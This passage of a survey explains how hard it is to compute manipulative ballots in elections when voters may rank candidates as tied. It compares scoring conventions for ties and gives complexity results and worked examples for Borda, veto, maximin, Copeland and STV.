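# The complexity of manipulating elections when voters may rank candidates as tied

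## The manipulation problem and what was known for strict rankings

Manipulation in voting means casting a ballot that misstates one's own preferences in order to get a better result. Theorists proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule leaves room for it. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much computation a voter, or a group of voters, needs to find a ballot that works. Most of their results assume that every voter submits a strict ranking, an order of all the candidates with no ties, but many real voters do not. Menon and Larson's *Computational Aspects of Strategic Behaviour in Elections with Top-Truncated Ballots* mentions the elections for the President of Ireland, where a voter may rank only some of the candidates. Whether allowing ties makes manipulation easier or harder to compute than it is with strict rankings depends on the voting rule.

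Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give a small example of a voter who gains by voting insincerely. Three voters choose among a, b and c by plurality, where a candidate gets one point for each ballot that ranks it first and the candidate with the most points wins. Ties go to the candidate earlier in the alphabet. Voter 1 puts a first and voter 2 puts b first. Voter 3 knows how the other two vote, and prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes sincerely, the three candidates tie and a, voter 3's least preferred candidate, wins. If voter 3 ranks b first instead, b wins by two points to one.

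The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that accept any ranking of three or more candidates and always return a single winner. Under every such rule, one fixed voter dictates the result, some candidate can never win, or a voter can gain from an insincere ballot in some elections.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed a way around the theorem. A successful manipulation may exist but take too long to find, even for a voter who knows every other ballot. Their example was second-order Copeland, a rule from chess tournaments. Copeland's method ranks candidates by head-to-head wins minus losses, and the second-order version breaks a tie in favour of the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total of Copeland scores. Counting the votes is easy, but finding a manipulating ballot is hard because moving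 the favourite up can also improve rivals' scores. A field of research grew out of this idea, though researchers still dispute how much protection it gives in practice, since this kind of hardness concerns the worst case.

### The problem, exactly

The usual definition comes from *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* by Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm. The input is a list of candidates, the sincere voters' ballots and weights, the manipulators' weights, and one named candidate. A voter of weight w counts as w voters, as when a party votes as a bloc or a delegate speaks for a state. In *constructive manipulation* the named candidate is the manipulators' favourite, p, and the task is to decide whether they can vote so that p wins. In *destructive manipulation* it is a candidate they dislike, h, and the task is to decide whether they can stop h from winning.

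The test does not depend on the coalition's true preferences. To find the best result it can get, a coalition can run the test for each candidate in turn, which multiplies the work by at most the number of candidates.

The definition assumes that the manipulators know all the other ballots. This assumption is unrealistic but deliberate. Full knowledge is a special case of any model of partial knowledge, so a problem that is hard with full knowledge is also hard with partial knowledge. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that, under weak assumptions, if manipulation is hard for a weighted coalition with full knowledge, it is also hard for a single voter who is uncertain about the other ballots.

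The problem must also specify whether a candidate who ties for first place wins. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example using the Borda rule, which with four candidates gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place. Two sincere voters cast the ballots c > a > b > p and b > c > a > p, so a has 3 points, b has 4, c has 5 and p has none. Two manipulators want p to win. If they vote p > b > a > c and p > a > c > b, all four candidates end on 6 points, so whether p wins depends on how the tie is treated.

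In the *co-winner model* the manipulators have succeeded, because p is among the winners. In the *unique-winner model*, where p must win alone, they have failed, and no other pair of ballots would have helped. Two votes can bring p to at most 6 points. The three rivals already hold 12 points between them and the manipulators must give them another 6, so the rivals average 6 and at least one of them finishes with 6 or more. *Ties Matter* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) equates the co-winner model with breaking every final tie in the manipulators' favour, and the unique-winner model with breaking every final tie against them. Work on ballots with ties tends to use the co-winner model, which is the standard one in, for example, *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015).

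### P, NP-completeness and Partition

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm, and "easy" in this literature means "in P". NP is a wider class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Manipulation is in NP under every rule whose winner is easy to compute, because a computer given the coalition's ballots can count the votes and check whether p won.

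A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November 2026. So "hard" here means that no fast algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

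Partition is the NP-complete problem behind most results on weighted voters. The problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum. The list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 can be split, since 6 + 10 = 3 + 5 + 8 = 16. If 14 replaces the 10, the total becomes 36 and no selection adds up to 18, so the list cannot be split. Trying every selection is feasible for five numbers, but each further number doubles the count, and a hundred numbers allow about 10^30 selections.

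Manipulation can be proved NP-complete with a *reduction*, a fast procedure that turns any Partition list into an election in which the coalition can succeed exactly when the list can be split into two parts with equal sums. Conitzer and colleagues give a short one for the veto rule, under which each ballot gives one point to every candidate except the one in last place. The list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 serves as an example.

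Consider a veto election with three candidates, a, b and p. Sincere ballots of total weight 31 read a > b > p. The coalition has five members, whose weights are the numbers on the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 doubled, for a total of 64. The manipulators have no reason to veto p, so p finishes with 64 points. Without any vetoes from the coalition, a and b would each finish with 95, so p wins only if each of them receives vetoes of weight at least 31. Because the manipulators' weights are all even, each rival must receive at least 32, and because the coalition's total weight is 64, each must receive exactly 32. This is possible here: the members with weights 12 and 20 veto a, and the other three veto b, leaving both rivals with 63 points. If the list were 3, 5, 6, 8, 14, and the sincere weight were raised to 35 to match, no allocation of vetoes would work. Because p either wins alone or does not win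 at all, the same construction covers both the unique-winner and co-winner models.

The original proof describes the sincere ballots as many separate voters. *Dichotomy for Voting Systems* (Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2005) points out that when the numbers have many digits, this makes the election exponentially larger than the Partition list. Using a single voter of large weight instead solves the problem. The size of the numbers matters because Partition is hard only when they are large relative to their count. If they are small, a program can tabulate every reachable sum and read off the answer. Hardness proofs of this type therefore apply to coalitions whose weights may be very large.

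The veto example also indicates where ties on the ballot could make a difference. The manipulators' difficulty is that each of them can withhold a point from a or b, but not both. If a ballot could rank a and b tied for last, and the rule gave neither of them a point, the coalition would not have to divide its vetoes between them.

### Results for strict rankings

A *scoring rule* is a voting rule that gives s1 points for first place, s2 for second and so on, never increasing, and elects the candidate with the highest total. Plurality, veto and Borda are scoring rules, and so is k-approval, which gives one point to each of the top k candidates. *Maximin* elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. *Copeland^α* gives one point for each head-to-head win and α points for each head-to-head tie, with α between 0 and 1. When α = ½, it ranks candidates in the same order as wins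 minus losses. *Single transferable vote* (STV) repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate.

**One manipulator.** Bartholdi and colleagues found a greedy method that settles many cases:

1. Put p first.
2. For the next place, look for any remaining candidate who can stand there without beating p, and put that candidate in.
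3. If the ballot fills up, p wins with it. If at some place nobody fits, no ballot makes p win.

The method is correct whenever the rule gives each candidate a score, elects the candidate with the highest score, and never lowers a candidate's score when the voter ranks that candidate above additional rivals. The voter's ballot then affects a candidate's score only through the set of rivals ranked below that candidate, not their order. Plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland with α = ½ meet these conditions. STV does not, because the order of elimination determines which rivals p faces later. In *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, Bartholdi and Orlin (1991) proved that manipulating STV is NP-complete even for a single voter without weights.

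**Small coalitions without weights.** Two manipulators who take turns voting greedily can fail even when a successful pair of ballots exists. In the four-candidate Borda election above, the first casts p > a > b > c, which leaves a, b and c on 5 points each and p on 3. The second can raise p to 6 but must give 2 points to another candidate, who then has 7. In the pair that succeeds, the first ballot looks worse on its own than p > a > b > c.

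Davies and colleagues proved that Borda manipulation by two unweighted voters is NP-complete. Their reduction starts from Permutation Sum, the problem of deciding whether n given numbers that add up to n(n + 1) can be produced by adding two orderings of 1, …, n place by place. For example, the numbers 3, 4, 5 can be produced this way, since (1, 3, 2) + (2, 1, 3) = (3, 4, 5). In the election they build, both manipulators must put p first, one harmless candidate second and one dangerous rival last. Each of the other n rivals can receive no more points than its gap to p allows. These gaps add up to the number of points the manipulators must give out, so each rival must receive exactly its limit. Unlike Partition, Permutation Sum stays hard when the numbers are small, so the proof does not need weights. It does need a number of candidates that grows with n.

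Manipulating maximin is also hard with two unweighted manipulators. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008) proved in *Copeland Voting* that manipulating Copeland^α is hard with two manipulators for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1 except ½, although it is easy with one. Their method does not work for α = 0, ½ or 1. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016) showed that manipulation by a coalition of any size can be solved in polynomial time under every scoring rule that uses a constant number of different point values. These rules include veto and k-approval but not Borda, which has as many values as candidates.

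If the number of candidates is fixed as well, manipulation by an unweighted coalition is easy under all these rules. The manipulators are interchangeable, so the number of ways to divide them among the possible rankings grows only polynomially with the size of the coalition. With three candidates there are six rankings, and ten manipulators can be divided among them in 3,003 ways. If the ten have different weights, it matters who casts which vote, and there are 6^10 possibilities, more than 60 million. Studies of elections with few candidates therefore concentrate on weighted voters.

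**Weighted coalitions.** Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra settled the complexity of constructive manipulation for all scoring rules. With a fixed number of candidates, the problem is in P if s2 = s3 = … = sm, and NP-complete otherwise. The easy cases are the trivial rule, which gives every candidate the same score, and plurality with its rescaled copies, where the coalition puts p first and the order of the rest doesn't matter. If a rule gives different scores to any two positions below first, the coalition must decide which rival gets the higher score, and this choice can encode Partition. The proof follows the veto argument. Two rivals can each receive exactly half of the coalition's support without stopping p from winning, and extra sincere voters keep all other candidates out of contention. The result holds in both winner models.

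Manipulation under maximin becomes NP-complete at four candidates. Conitzer and colleagues showed that with three candidates, if any manipulation succeeds, then one succeeds in which all manipulators cast the same vote, so it is enough to try p > a > b and p > b > a.

They proved the same for Copeland with α = ½ and three candidates, but their algorithm decides only whether p can be the unique winner. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that deciding whether p can be made a co-winner is NP-complete with three candidates for every α below 1. For example, suppose half the sincere weight votes a > b > p, the other half votes b > a > p, and the coalition weighs as much as all the sincere voters together. If every manipulator ranks p first, p ties with both a and b and scores 2α. If a then beats b, a scores 1 + α, which is more, and the same holds for b if b beats a. p is therefore a co-winner only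 if a and b tie, which requires an even split of the coalition's weights. In the unique-winner model, p cannot win this election however the coalition votes. At α = 1, the rule known as Llull, a scores only 2 points by beating b, the same as p, so p is a co-winner however the weights are split.

Destructive manipulation, which aims to stop a candidate from winning, is easy for all the score-based rules here, with weights and any number of candidates, as long as ranking a candidate higher never lowers its score. But Conitzer and colleagues proved that the weighted problem is again NP-complete for STV with three or more candidates, by another reduction from Partition.

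Walsh (2011) surveyed many of these results in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* The table gives those relevant to the comparison with tied ballots. The number of candidates is unlimited in the two unweighted columns and fixed in the weighted columns.

| Rule, strict rankings | One manipulator, unweighted | Two manipulators, unweighted | Weighted coalition, p to win | Weighted coalition, h to lose |
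|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | P | P | P |
| Veto | P | P | NP-complete from 3 candidates | P |
| Borda | P | NP-complete | NP-complete from 3 | P |
| STV | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete from 3 | NP-complete from 3 |
| Copeland, α = ½ | P | open in 2008 | NP-complete from 3 (co-winner) or 4 (unique winner) | P |
| Maximin | P | NP-complete | NP-complete from 4 | P |

### Tied ballots and tied winners

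Several papers with "Ties Matter" in their titles are about something other than ballots, which has misled readers. *Ties Matter* (Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon, 2011) studies what happens when several candidates share the highest score and one must be chosen. The greedy method still works if a fixed order of the candidates breaks the tie, and every scoring rule remains easy for one manipulator if the winner is drawn uniformly at random from the tied candidates. Manipulation becomes hard when arbitrary polynomial-time tie-breaking rules are allowed.

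Instead of choosing a tied candidate at random, Aziz and colleagues draw one of the submitted votes at random and elect the tied candidate it ranks highest. Suppose half the voters submit a > b > c and the other half c > b > a, under Borda. All three candidates tie. Choosing a random candidate gives each a one-third chance of winning, whereas drawing a random ballot gives a and c one half each and b no chance. Under this tie-breaking rule, manipulating Borda is NP-complete even for a single manipulator. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*, Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) studied what a chair can bring about by breaking ties. This problem is trivial when the chair makes one choice at the end, but NP-complete for STV, where ties may occur in many rounds. The 2008 Copeland paper deals with ties in head-to-head contests between two candidates. Voters submit strict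 rankings in all four papers.

A tie on a ballot means that one voter ranks two or more candidates equally. The most general form is the *weak order*, which allows ties at any position, as in a > b ~ c > d, where ~ marks the tie. A *top order*, or truncated ballot, allows ties only among the candidates in last place, so the voter ranks a few favourites and leaves the rest tied. A *bottom order* allows ties only among the candidates in first place. Each voting rule needs a convention for counting ballots with ties, and several exist for scoring rules.

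If an odd number of voters, each with weight 1, all submit strict rankings, no head-to-head contest can be tied, so the value of α in Copeland^α does not affect the result. A single ballot with a ~ b can make the head-to-head contest between a and b a tie, and the value of α may then affect the result.

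## How voting rules count tied candidates

How a voting rule counts ballots with ties can change the winner, and it determines what a manipulator gains by ranking two rivals equally.

### Types of ballot

With candidates a, b, c and d, the ballot a > b ~ c > d ties the middle pair, so it is a weak order but neither a top order nor a bottom order. The ballot a > b > c ~ d ties the last two candidates and is a top order, while a ~ b > c > d ties the first two and is a bottom order. Each name refers to the end of the ballot where the ranking is strict. A strict ranking such as a > b > c > d counts as all three, so an election that allows ties still accepts every strict ranking.

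Three candidates allow 13 weak orders (rankings that may include ties) and four allow 75, compared with 6 and 24 strict rankings (*Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks*, 2026). The extra ballots may give manipulators an easier way to win. But sincere voters can also use ties, and their ballots can then produce totals that no set of strict rankings would give, which may make the manipulators' problem harder.

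Public elections that allow incomplete ballots usually allow only top orders. In *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, Narodytska and Walsh (2014) cite elections to the Maltese parliament and the Legislative Assembly of the Australian Capital Territory, where voters rank as many or as few candidates as they wish. Other names for these ballots include partial votes, top-truncated votes and, in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), linear orders with bottom indifference.

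### Indifference or missing information

A voter who ranks only two candidates may like the others equally, or may know too little about them to rank them. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, give both as reasons for allowing ties. An indifferent voter who is forced to choose has to report a preference they don't have, and allowing ties lets a voter who lacks information still vote sincerely.

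Research on manipulation mostly treats a tie as indifference between candidates. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2015), in *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties*, argue that a voter may see two candidates as equal, so a ballot with a tie is complete and the rule should count it as it stands. Treating the tie as missing information creates a different problem, which concerns the strict rankings the voter might have submitted. The distinction doesn't matter for a manipulator's own ballot, because a manipulator ties two candidates only because of how the rule counts the tie.

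### Four ways to score a tie

Scoring rules have four common conventions for ties, which Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra define for all weak orders. A ballot consists of groups G1 > G2 > … > Gr, where candidates in the same group are tied. For example, a > b ~ c > d has the groups {a}, {b, c} and {d}. In an election with m candidates, a group Gi with g members and k candidates above it occupies places k + 1 to k + g. Each member of the group receives these points, with the Borda result for a > b ~ c > d on the right.

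| Scheme | Points for each member of Gi | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min | score of place k + g, the lowest the group occupies | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Max | score of place k + 1, the highest the group occupies | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | mean score of places k + 1 to k + g | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Round-down | score of place m − r + i | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On a strict ranking, every group has one member and all four schemes give the usual scores. Under Borda, min gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it. Max adds one point to the min score for each candidate tied with it, and average adds half a point. Round-down gives one point for each group below, however large the group is.

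The four schemes also apply when a ballot has several ties. In an example from *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2016), the ballot a ~ b > c ~ d > e under five-candidate Borda gives a and b 3 points each under min, 4 under max, 3.5 under average and 2 under round-down.

The names of these schemes vary between papers. Narodytska and Walsh use "round up" for giving unranked candidates 0 points, which is the same as min on top orders if last place scores 0. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) uses the same three schemes (round-up, round-down and average) for truncated ballots. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*, call min, max and average the pessimistic, optimistic and averaged Borda rules. They mention that max is also called "modified Borda", the name Narodytska and Walsh use for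 round-down.

This clash of names does not affect who wins when every ballot is a top order. If a voter ranks k of the m candidates, Borda with round-down gives the ranked candidates k, k − 1, …, 1 points and the others 0. Max gives every candidate m − k − 1 points more, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the two schemes elect the same candidates. The winners can differ when ties appear higher on the ballot. On a > b ~ c > d, for example, b leads d by 2 points under max and by 1 under round-down.

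Round-down is close to what Borda proposed. According to *The original Borda count and partial voting* (Emerson, 2013), Borda gave 1 point to the last candidate a voter ranked, 2 to the one before, and so on, so a voter who ranked only one candidate gave that candidate 1 point. If first place is worth the same however many candidates a voter ranks, voters have a reason to rank only one, and if everyone does so, the Borda count becomes a plurality vote. Narodytska and Walsh report that truncated lists were one reason given for why the French Academy dropped the Borda count. They also report that the Irish Green Party elects its chair with the round-down version.

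The choice of scheme can change the result even when nobody manipulates. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with nine voters and four candidates. Four voters rank only a. The other five rank a last, with the ballots b > c > d > a (twice), c > d > b > a, d > b > c > a and d > c > b > a. Under Borda with min, a gets 12 points and the others get 10 each, so a wins even though a majority prefers every other candidate to a. Under average, the four short ballots also give 1 point each to b, c and d, so b, c and d beat a with 14 points each. They also beat a under max, 18 to 12, and under round-down, 10 to 4.

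### Plurality with ties and approval voting

Under plurality with max, every candidate in the top group receives the full point for first place. The ballot a ~ c > b > d gives one point each to a and c and none to b and d. Under approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A voter who approves a and c gives the same points as this ballot. Plurality with max on bottom orders is therefore approval voting, as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra point out.

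For the same ballot, average gives a and c half a point each. Min gives them the score of second place, which is 0, and round-down also gives them 0, so the ballot has no effect under either scheme. Plurality with round-down ignores every ballot that contains a tie, even one that ranks p alone in first place and ties everyone else. With m candidates in r groups, the top group receives the score of place m − r + 1, which is first place only if r = m.

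### Why round-down can break monotonicity

A rule is monotonic if moving a winning candidate up on one ballot, without reordering the others, keeps that candidate among the winners and adds no new ones. In a later version of *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra note that scoring rules with min, max or average are monotonic, because the raised candidate cannot lose points and no other candidate can gain any. Scoring rules with round-down are not monotonic in general.

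Their counterexample has five candidates and a scoring rule with 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. One ballot is a > b ~ c > d > e. It has only four groups, so under round-down no candidate gets the 10 points. Instead, a gets 3 points, b and c get 2 each, d gets 1 and e gets 0. The other ballot, c > a > d > b > e, has no ties, so c gets 10 points and a gets 3. Candidate c wins with 12 points to a's 6. If the first voter instead ranks c above b and submits a > c > b > d > e, the ballot has five groups, so a gets 10 points and c gets 3. Then a and c tie for the win with 13 points each.

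Breaking the tie between b and c gave c one more point but gave candidate a seven more. If a third voter sincerely submits d > a > c > b > e, c wins before the change with 14 points, against 13 for d and 9 for a. After the first voter moves c up, a has 16 points and c has 15, so c loses.

The Borda rule avoids the problem because its scores fall by one point at each place. Raising a winner adds at most one group to the ballot, so no other candidate gains more than one point, while the raised candidate gains at least one.

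### One manipulator under all four schemes

Consider a three-candidate Borda election that awards 2, 1 and 0 points. The two sincere ballots are a > b ~ p and b > a ~ p. One manipulator wants p to be among the winners and can submit either the tied ballot p > a ~ b or the strict ballot p > a > b. The table lists the scores of a, b and p in that order.

| Scheme | Sincere ballots only | After p > a ~ b | After p > a > b |
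|---|---|---|---|
| Min | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 2: p co-wins | 3, 2, 2: p loses |
| Average | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 3, 3, 3: p co-wins | 3.5, 2.5, 3: p loses |
| Max | 3, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 4: p co-wins | 4, 3, 4: p co-wins |
| Round-down | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1: p co-wins | 2, 1, 2: p co-wins |

The ballot p > b > a has the same effect as p > a > b with a and b swapped. So the manipulator needs the tie under min and average, but a strict ballot works as well under max and round-down.

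The result depends on how much p gains on each rival. Under every scheme, the strict ballot p > a > b gains p 1 point on a and 2 points on b. The tied ballot gains p 2 points on both rivals under min, which no strict ballot can do. Under average it gains 1.5 on both, the same as half a vote for p > a > b and half for p > b > a. Under max and round-down it gains only 1 on both, so a strict ballot is at least as good against each rival.

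Narodytska and Walsh illustrate the advantage of truncated ballots with a similar election, but their example is wrong as printed. The sincere ballots, a > b > p and b > a > p, give a and b 3 points each, while a single manipulator can raise p only to 2. The example works if each sincere voter ranks only one candidate, as in the table.

### Head-to-head rules

Copeland and maximin compare candidates two at a time. A voter who ranks a and b equally supports neither in the contest between them. Unranked candidates count as tied with one another and below every ranked candidate. Narodytska and Walsh note that the Free Software Foundation Europe counts incomplete ballots this way in its elections, which use the Schulze rule, another head-to-head method.

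Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra say that candidate a beats candidate b head-to-head if more voters prefer a to b than b to a. The formula printed in Narodytska and Walsh's paper instead requires more than half of all voters to prefer a. On strict rankings the two conditions are equivalent, because every voter who does not prefer a to b prefers b to a. With ties they can differ. If four of nine voters prefer a, three prefer b and two rank them equally, a beats b under the first definition but not under the second, because four is less than half of nine.

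Narodytska and Walsh's own example for Copeland gives different results under the two definitions. The sincere ballots are a > b > c > p, b > c > a > p and p > c > a > b, and one manipulator ranks only p. Among the voters who express a preference, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one, and p ties with all three at two votes each. Every candidate has as many wins as losses, so p is a co-winner, as they state. Their printed formula instead compares each candidate's support with half of all four voters. A candidate with two votes gains no point, and a candidate with one vote loses a point, so a, b and c each score −1 and p wins alone with 0.

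The example also shows how a tied ballot can help a manipulator under a head-to-head rule. If the manipulator submits p > a > b > c instead, a beats b three to one and ties with c and p, which gives a the highest score. Any other strict ballot with p first likewise helps whichever rival it ranks second. Leaving a, b and c tied keeps them in a cycle in which none outscores the others.

Maximin is similarly ambiguous about how to measure the strength of a result. *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* counts the voters who prefer a to b, while other authors use the margin, which subtracts the number who prefer b to a. Both measures order the candidates the same way when rankings are strict, but the orders may differ when voters rank candidates as tied. In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) compare the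 margin version with one that measures a defeat by the number of votes on the winning side. On the ballots from the Govan ward in Glasgow's 2007 council election, the margin version selects Dornan and the winning-votes version selects Flanagan.

Averaged Borda scores can also be computed from head-to-head results. For each rival, a candidate gets one point from every voter who prefers it to that rival and half a point from every voter who ranks the two equally. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove the corresponding result for truncated ballots, that averaged Borda elects the candidate with the highest sum of head-to-head margins.

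### Elimination rules

An STV count may remove every candidate ranked on a truncated ballot. The ballot is then *exhausted*, and the remaining rounds ignore it.

Suppose four voters rank only a, three submit b > c, and two rank only c. STV removes c first. The two ballots for c rank no remaining candidate, so a defeats b by four votes to three, with fewer than half of the nine ballots. If those two voters had submitted c > b, b would have won by five to four. Something similar happened in the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives, one of the cases in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026). Mary Peltola won with 91,265 votes, fewer than the 94,286 needed for a majority of all ballots.

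For truncated ballots under STV, min, max and average all lead to the same eliminations. As long as a ranked candidate remains, the ballot has a single favourite, who gets the whole point. After that, all the remaining candidates tie on the ballot and receive equal points, which cannot affect who comes last. Dropping the ballot at that stage would therefore lead to the same eliminations.

A voting rule must also specify how to count ties among higher-ranked candidates. Under the Maine Legislature's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, a ballot is exhausted when its highest remaining rank holds more than one candidate. The ballot a > b ~ c > d counts for a, but if a is eliminated while b and c remain, it counts for nobody, even if d is still in the race. Delemazure and Peters study versions of STV that accept such ballots and give each candidate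 tied at the top either a full vote or an equal share of one.

Other elimination rules repeatedly remove candidates using one of the scoring schemes. Under elimination veto, each round removes the candidate whom the most ballots place last. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016) use min for this rule, so the ballot p > a ~ b counts against both a and b in the first round. If p is eliminated first, a and b each get no points from the ballot, and it no longer affects the result.

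## Algorithms: when ties make manipulation easy

A coalition that wants p to win would like to give points only to p. Strict rankings prevent this under a scoring rule, because every ballot gives out the same total number of points and the rivals get those that p does not. Some ways of counting ties let a voter withhold points from the rivals. The coalition may then have a *best ballot*, one that is at least as good for p as any other, however everyone else votes. If so, manipulation is easy to compute. The algorithm gives every manipulator the best ballot, counts the votes once and checks whether p wins.

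### The best ballot under min

Under min, for any scoring rule with scores s1 ≥ s2 ≥ … ≥ sm, a ballot that ranks p first and ties all the other candidates gives p the highest score, s1. The rivals share places 2 to m, so each gets the score of the lowest place, sm. The ballot therefore gives p a gain of s1 − sm on every rival, and no ballot can gain more on any of them.

Suppose some set of ballots makes p win. Replacing them one at a time with the tied ballot never reduces p's lead over any rival, so p still wins. This holds for any weights, any number of candidates and both winner models, whether or not the sincere voters use ties. Narodytska and Walsh used this ballot for Borda, and Menon and Larson extended the result to every scoring rule.

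Borda manipulation therefore drops from NP-complete to P in both of its hard cases, which are two unweighted manipulators and a weighted coalition with three candidates. In the four-candidate Borda election from the first section, two manipulators with strict ballots could at best tie p with its three rivals. If both instead submit p > a ~ b ~ c under min, the rivals gain no points and stay at 3, 4 and 5, so p wins alone with 6.

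The same happens in the veto election built from the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 14, where the coalition had a total weight of 72 and could not divide its vetoes evenly between a and b. Under min, if the whole coalition votes p > a ~ b, it gives no points to either rival. p then finishes with 72 points and each rival with 35, so p wins whether or not the list can be split evenly.

When a best ballot exists, manipulators who only care whether p wins also don't need to know how anyone else votes, because they would cast the same ballot regardless.

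Menon and Larson did not consider the result for min conclusive, because it might be due to a poor choice of scheme. Under min, manipulators have an incentive to treat every scoring rule as a kind of plurality.

### Plurality and veto under the other schemes

The tied ballot is strong under min because it gives p the full score for first place and gives every rival only the score for last place. Under each of the other schemes, the ballot loses at least one of these advantages for most rules, though plurality and veto are partial exceptions.

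Under plurality, a ballot that ranks p alone in first place gives the rivals no points. With average or max, such a ballot gives p one point whether or not the rivals are tied. With round-down, ballots with ties don't count under plurality, so the manipulators submit strict ballots with p first and the rest in any order. Manipulating plurality was already easy for strict rankings, and it stays easy under all four schemes.

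Weighted veto manipulation is NP-complete for three or more candidates with strict rankings, but it is in P under round-down for any number of candidates. This is because the tied ballot has two groups, so round-down gives p the score of the second-last place and its rivals the score of the last. Under veto these scores are 1 and 0, the largest possible difference. Under Borda, the same ballot gives p a lead of only one point per vote.

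Veto remains hard to manipulate under average and max. With three candidates, the tied ballot under average gives a and b half a point each, which only splits one veto between them. Under max it gives both a full point, which wastes the vote. In general, ties never help a manipulator under max, because breaking a tie leaves one member of the group with the same points and can only lower the others. Under average, manipulation remains NP-complete for all three-candidate rules except plurality. Under round-down, the only exceptions are plurality and veto. The next section gives the reductions.

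### Maximin when only supporters count

Menon and Larson looked for a rule where truncated ballots make manipulation easier "no matter how" the rule handles them, and proposed maximin. Conitzer and colleagues proved the hardness result for strict rankings and four candidates in the unique-winner model, and it also holds for co-winners.

Menon and Larson score a candidate by its lowest number of supporters against any opponent. The proof that manipulation becomes easy has three steps:

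1. Take any ballots that make p a winner and move p to the top of each. This cannot lower p's score or raise anyone else's.
2. Replace each ballot with p > (everyone else tied). Every manipulator still prefers p to each rival, so p's score stays the same.
3. The manipulators now support no rival against anyone. Each rival's results can only fall or stay the same, and so can its score.

So p still wins, and the tied ballot is a best ballot for any weights and any number of candidates. The proof also covers manipulators who may submit any weak order.

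### Maximin when margins count

The third step fails if the rule measures a head-to-head result by its margin (supporters minus opponents). A tie between a and b then leaves their margin unchanged, whereas ranking b above a lowers a's margin against b by one, so a strict ranking can hurt a more than a tie can.

Suppose two sincere voters cast a > b > c > p, two cast c > b > a > p, and three manipulators want p to win. Before the manipulators vote, a, b and c tie pairwise at two votes each, and each beats p four votes to none.

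If all three manipulators submit p > a ~ b ~ c, p loses to each rival by four votes to three and scores −1. The rivals still tie with one another, so each scores 0 and p loses the election. If the manipulators instead submit p > a > b > c, p > b > c > a and p > c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by four votes to three. Each rival now loses to another by one vote, so all four candidates score −1 and p is a co-winner.

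The table also includes the winning-votes version, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest.

| Maximin version | All three submit p > a ~ b ~ c | Three strict ballots in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of supporters | p 3, rivals 2: p wins alone | all 3: p co-wins |
| Margin | p −1, rivals 0: p loses | all −1: p co-wins |
| Winning votes (lower is better) | p 4, rivals undefeated: p loses | all 4: p co-wins |

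Under margins, the three manipulators cannot succeed by all casting the same ballot. The rival they ranked highest, alone or tied, would lose to no one and score at least 0, while p can score at most −1. The margin version therefore has no best ballot, and the manipulators have to coordinate. Menon and Larson's only condition on their claim is that the unranked candidates be tied and below the ranked ones. Both versions meet this condition, so the claim also requires the supporter count.

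The margin version is hard. The two versions coincide on strict rankings, where a margin is twice the number of supporters minus the number of voters. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011), which defines maximin by margins, gives the reduction behind the hardness result for two or more unweighted manipulators, starting from the problem of finding two paths through a network that share no point. A short argument shows that, for two manipulators in the co-winner model, manipulation remains hard when ballots may contain ties.

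Suppose the sincere ballots are strict, and two manipulators make p a co-winner with ballots that contain ties. They may as well both rank p alone in first place. Now break the ties in the first ballot by some fixed order of the rivals, and those in the second by the reverse order. p's score, q, does not change. Each rival was held to q or less by its margin against some opponent, and that margin must not rise above q. There are three cases to check if the opponent is another rival:

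- If both manipulators had strict preferences between the two, nothing changes.
- If both were indifferent, the two new preferences cancel out.
- If exactly one was indifferent, the margin may rise by one. But with strict sincere ballots, such a margin is odd when q is even and even when q is odd, so it was at most q − 1 and is now at most q.

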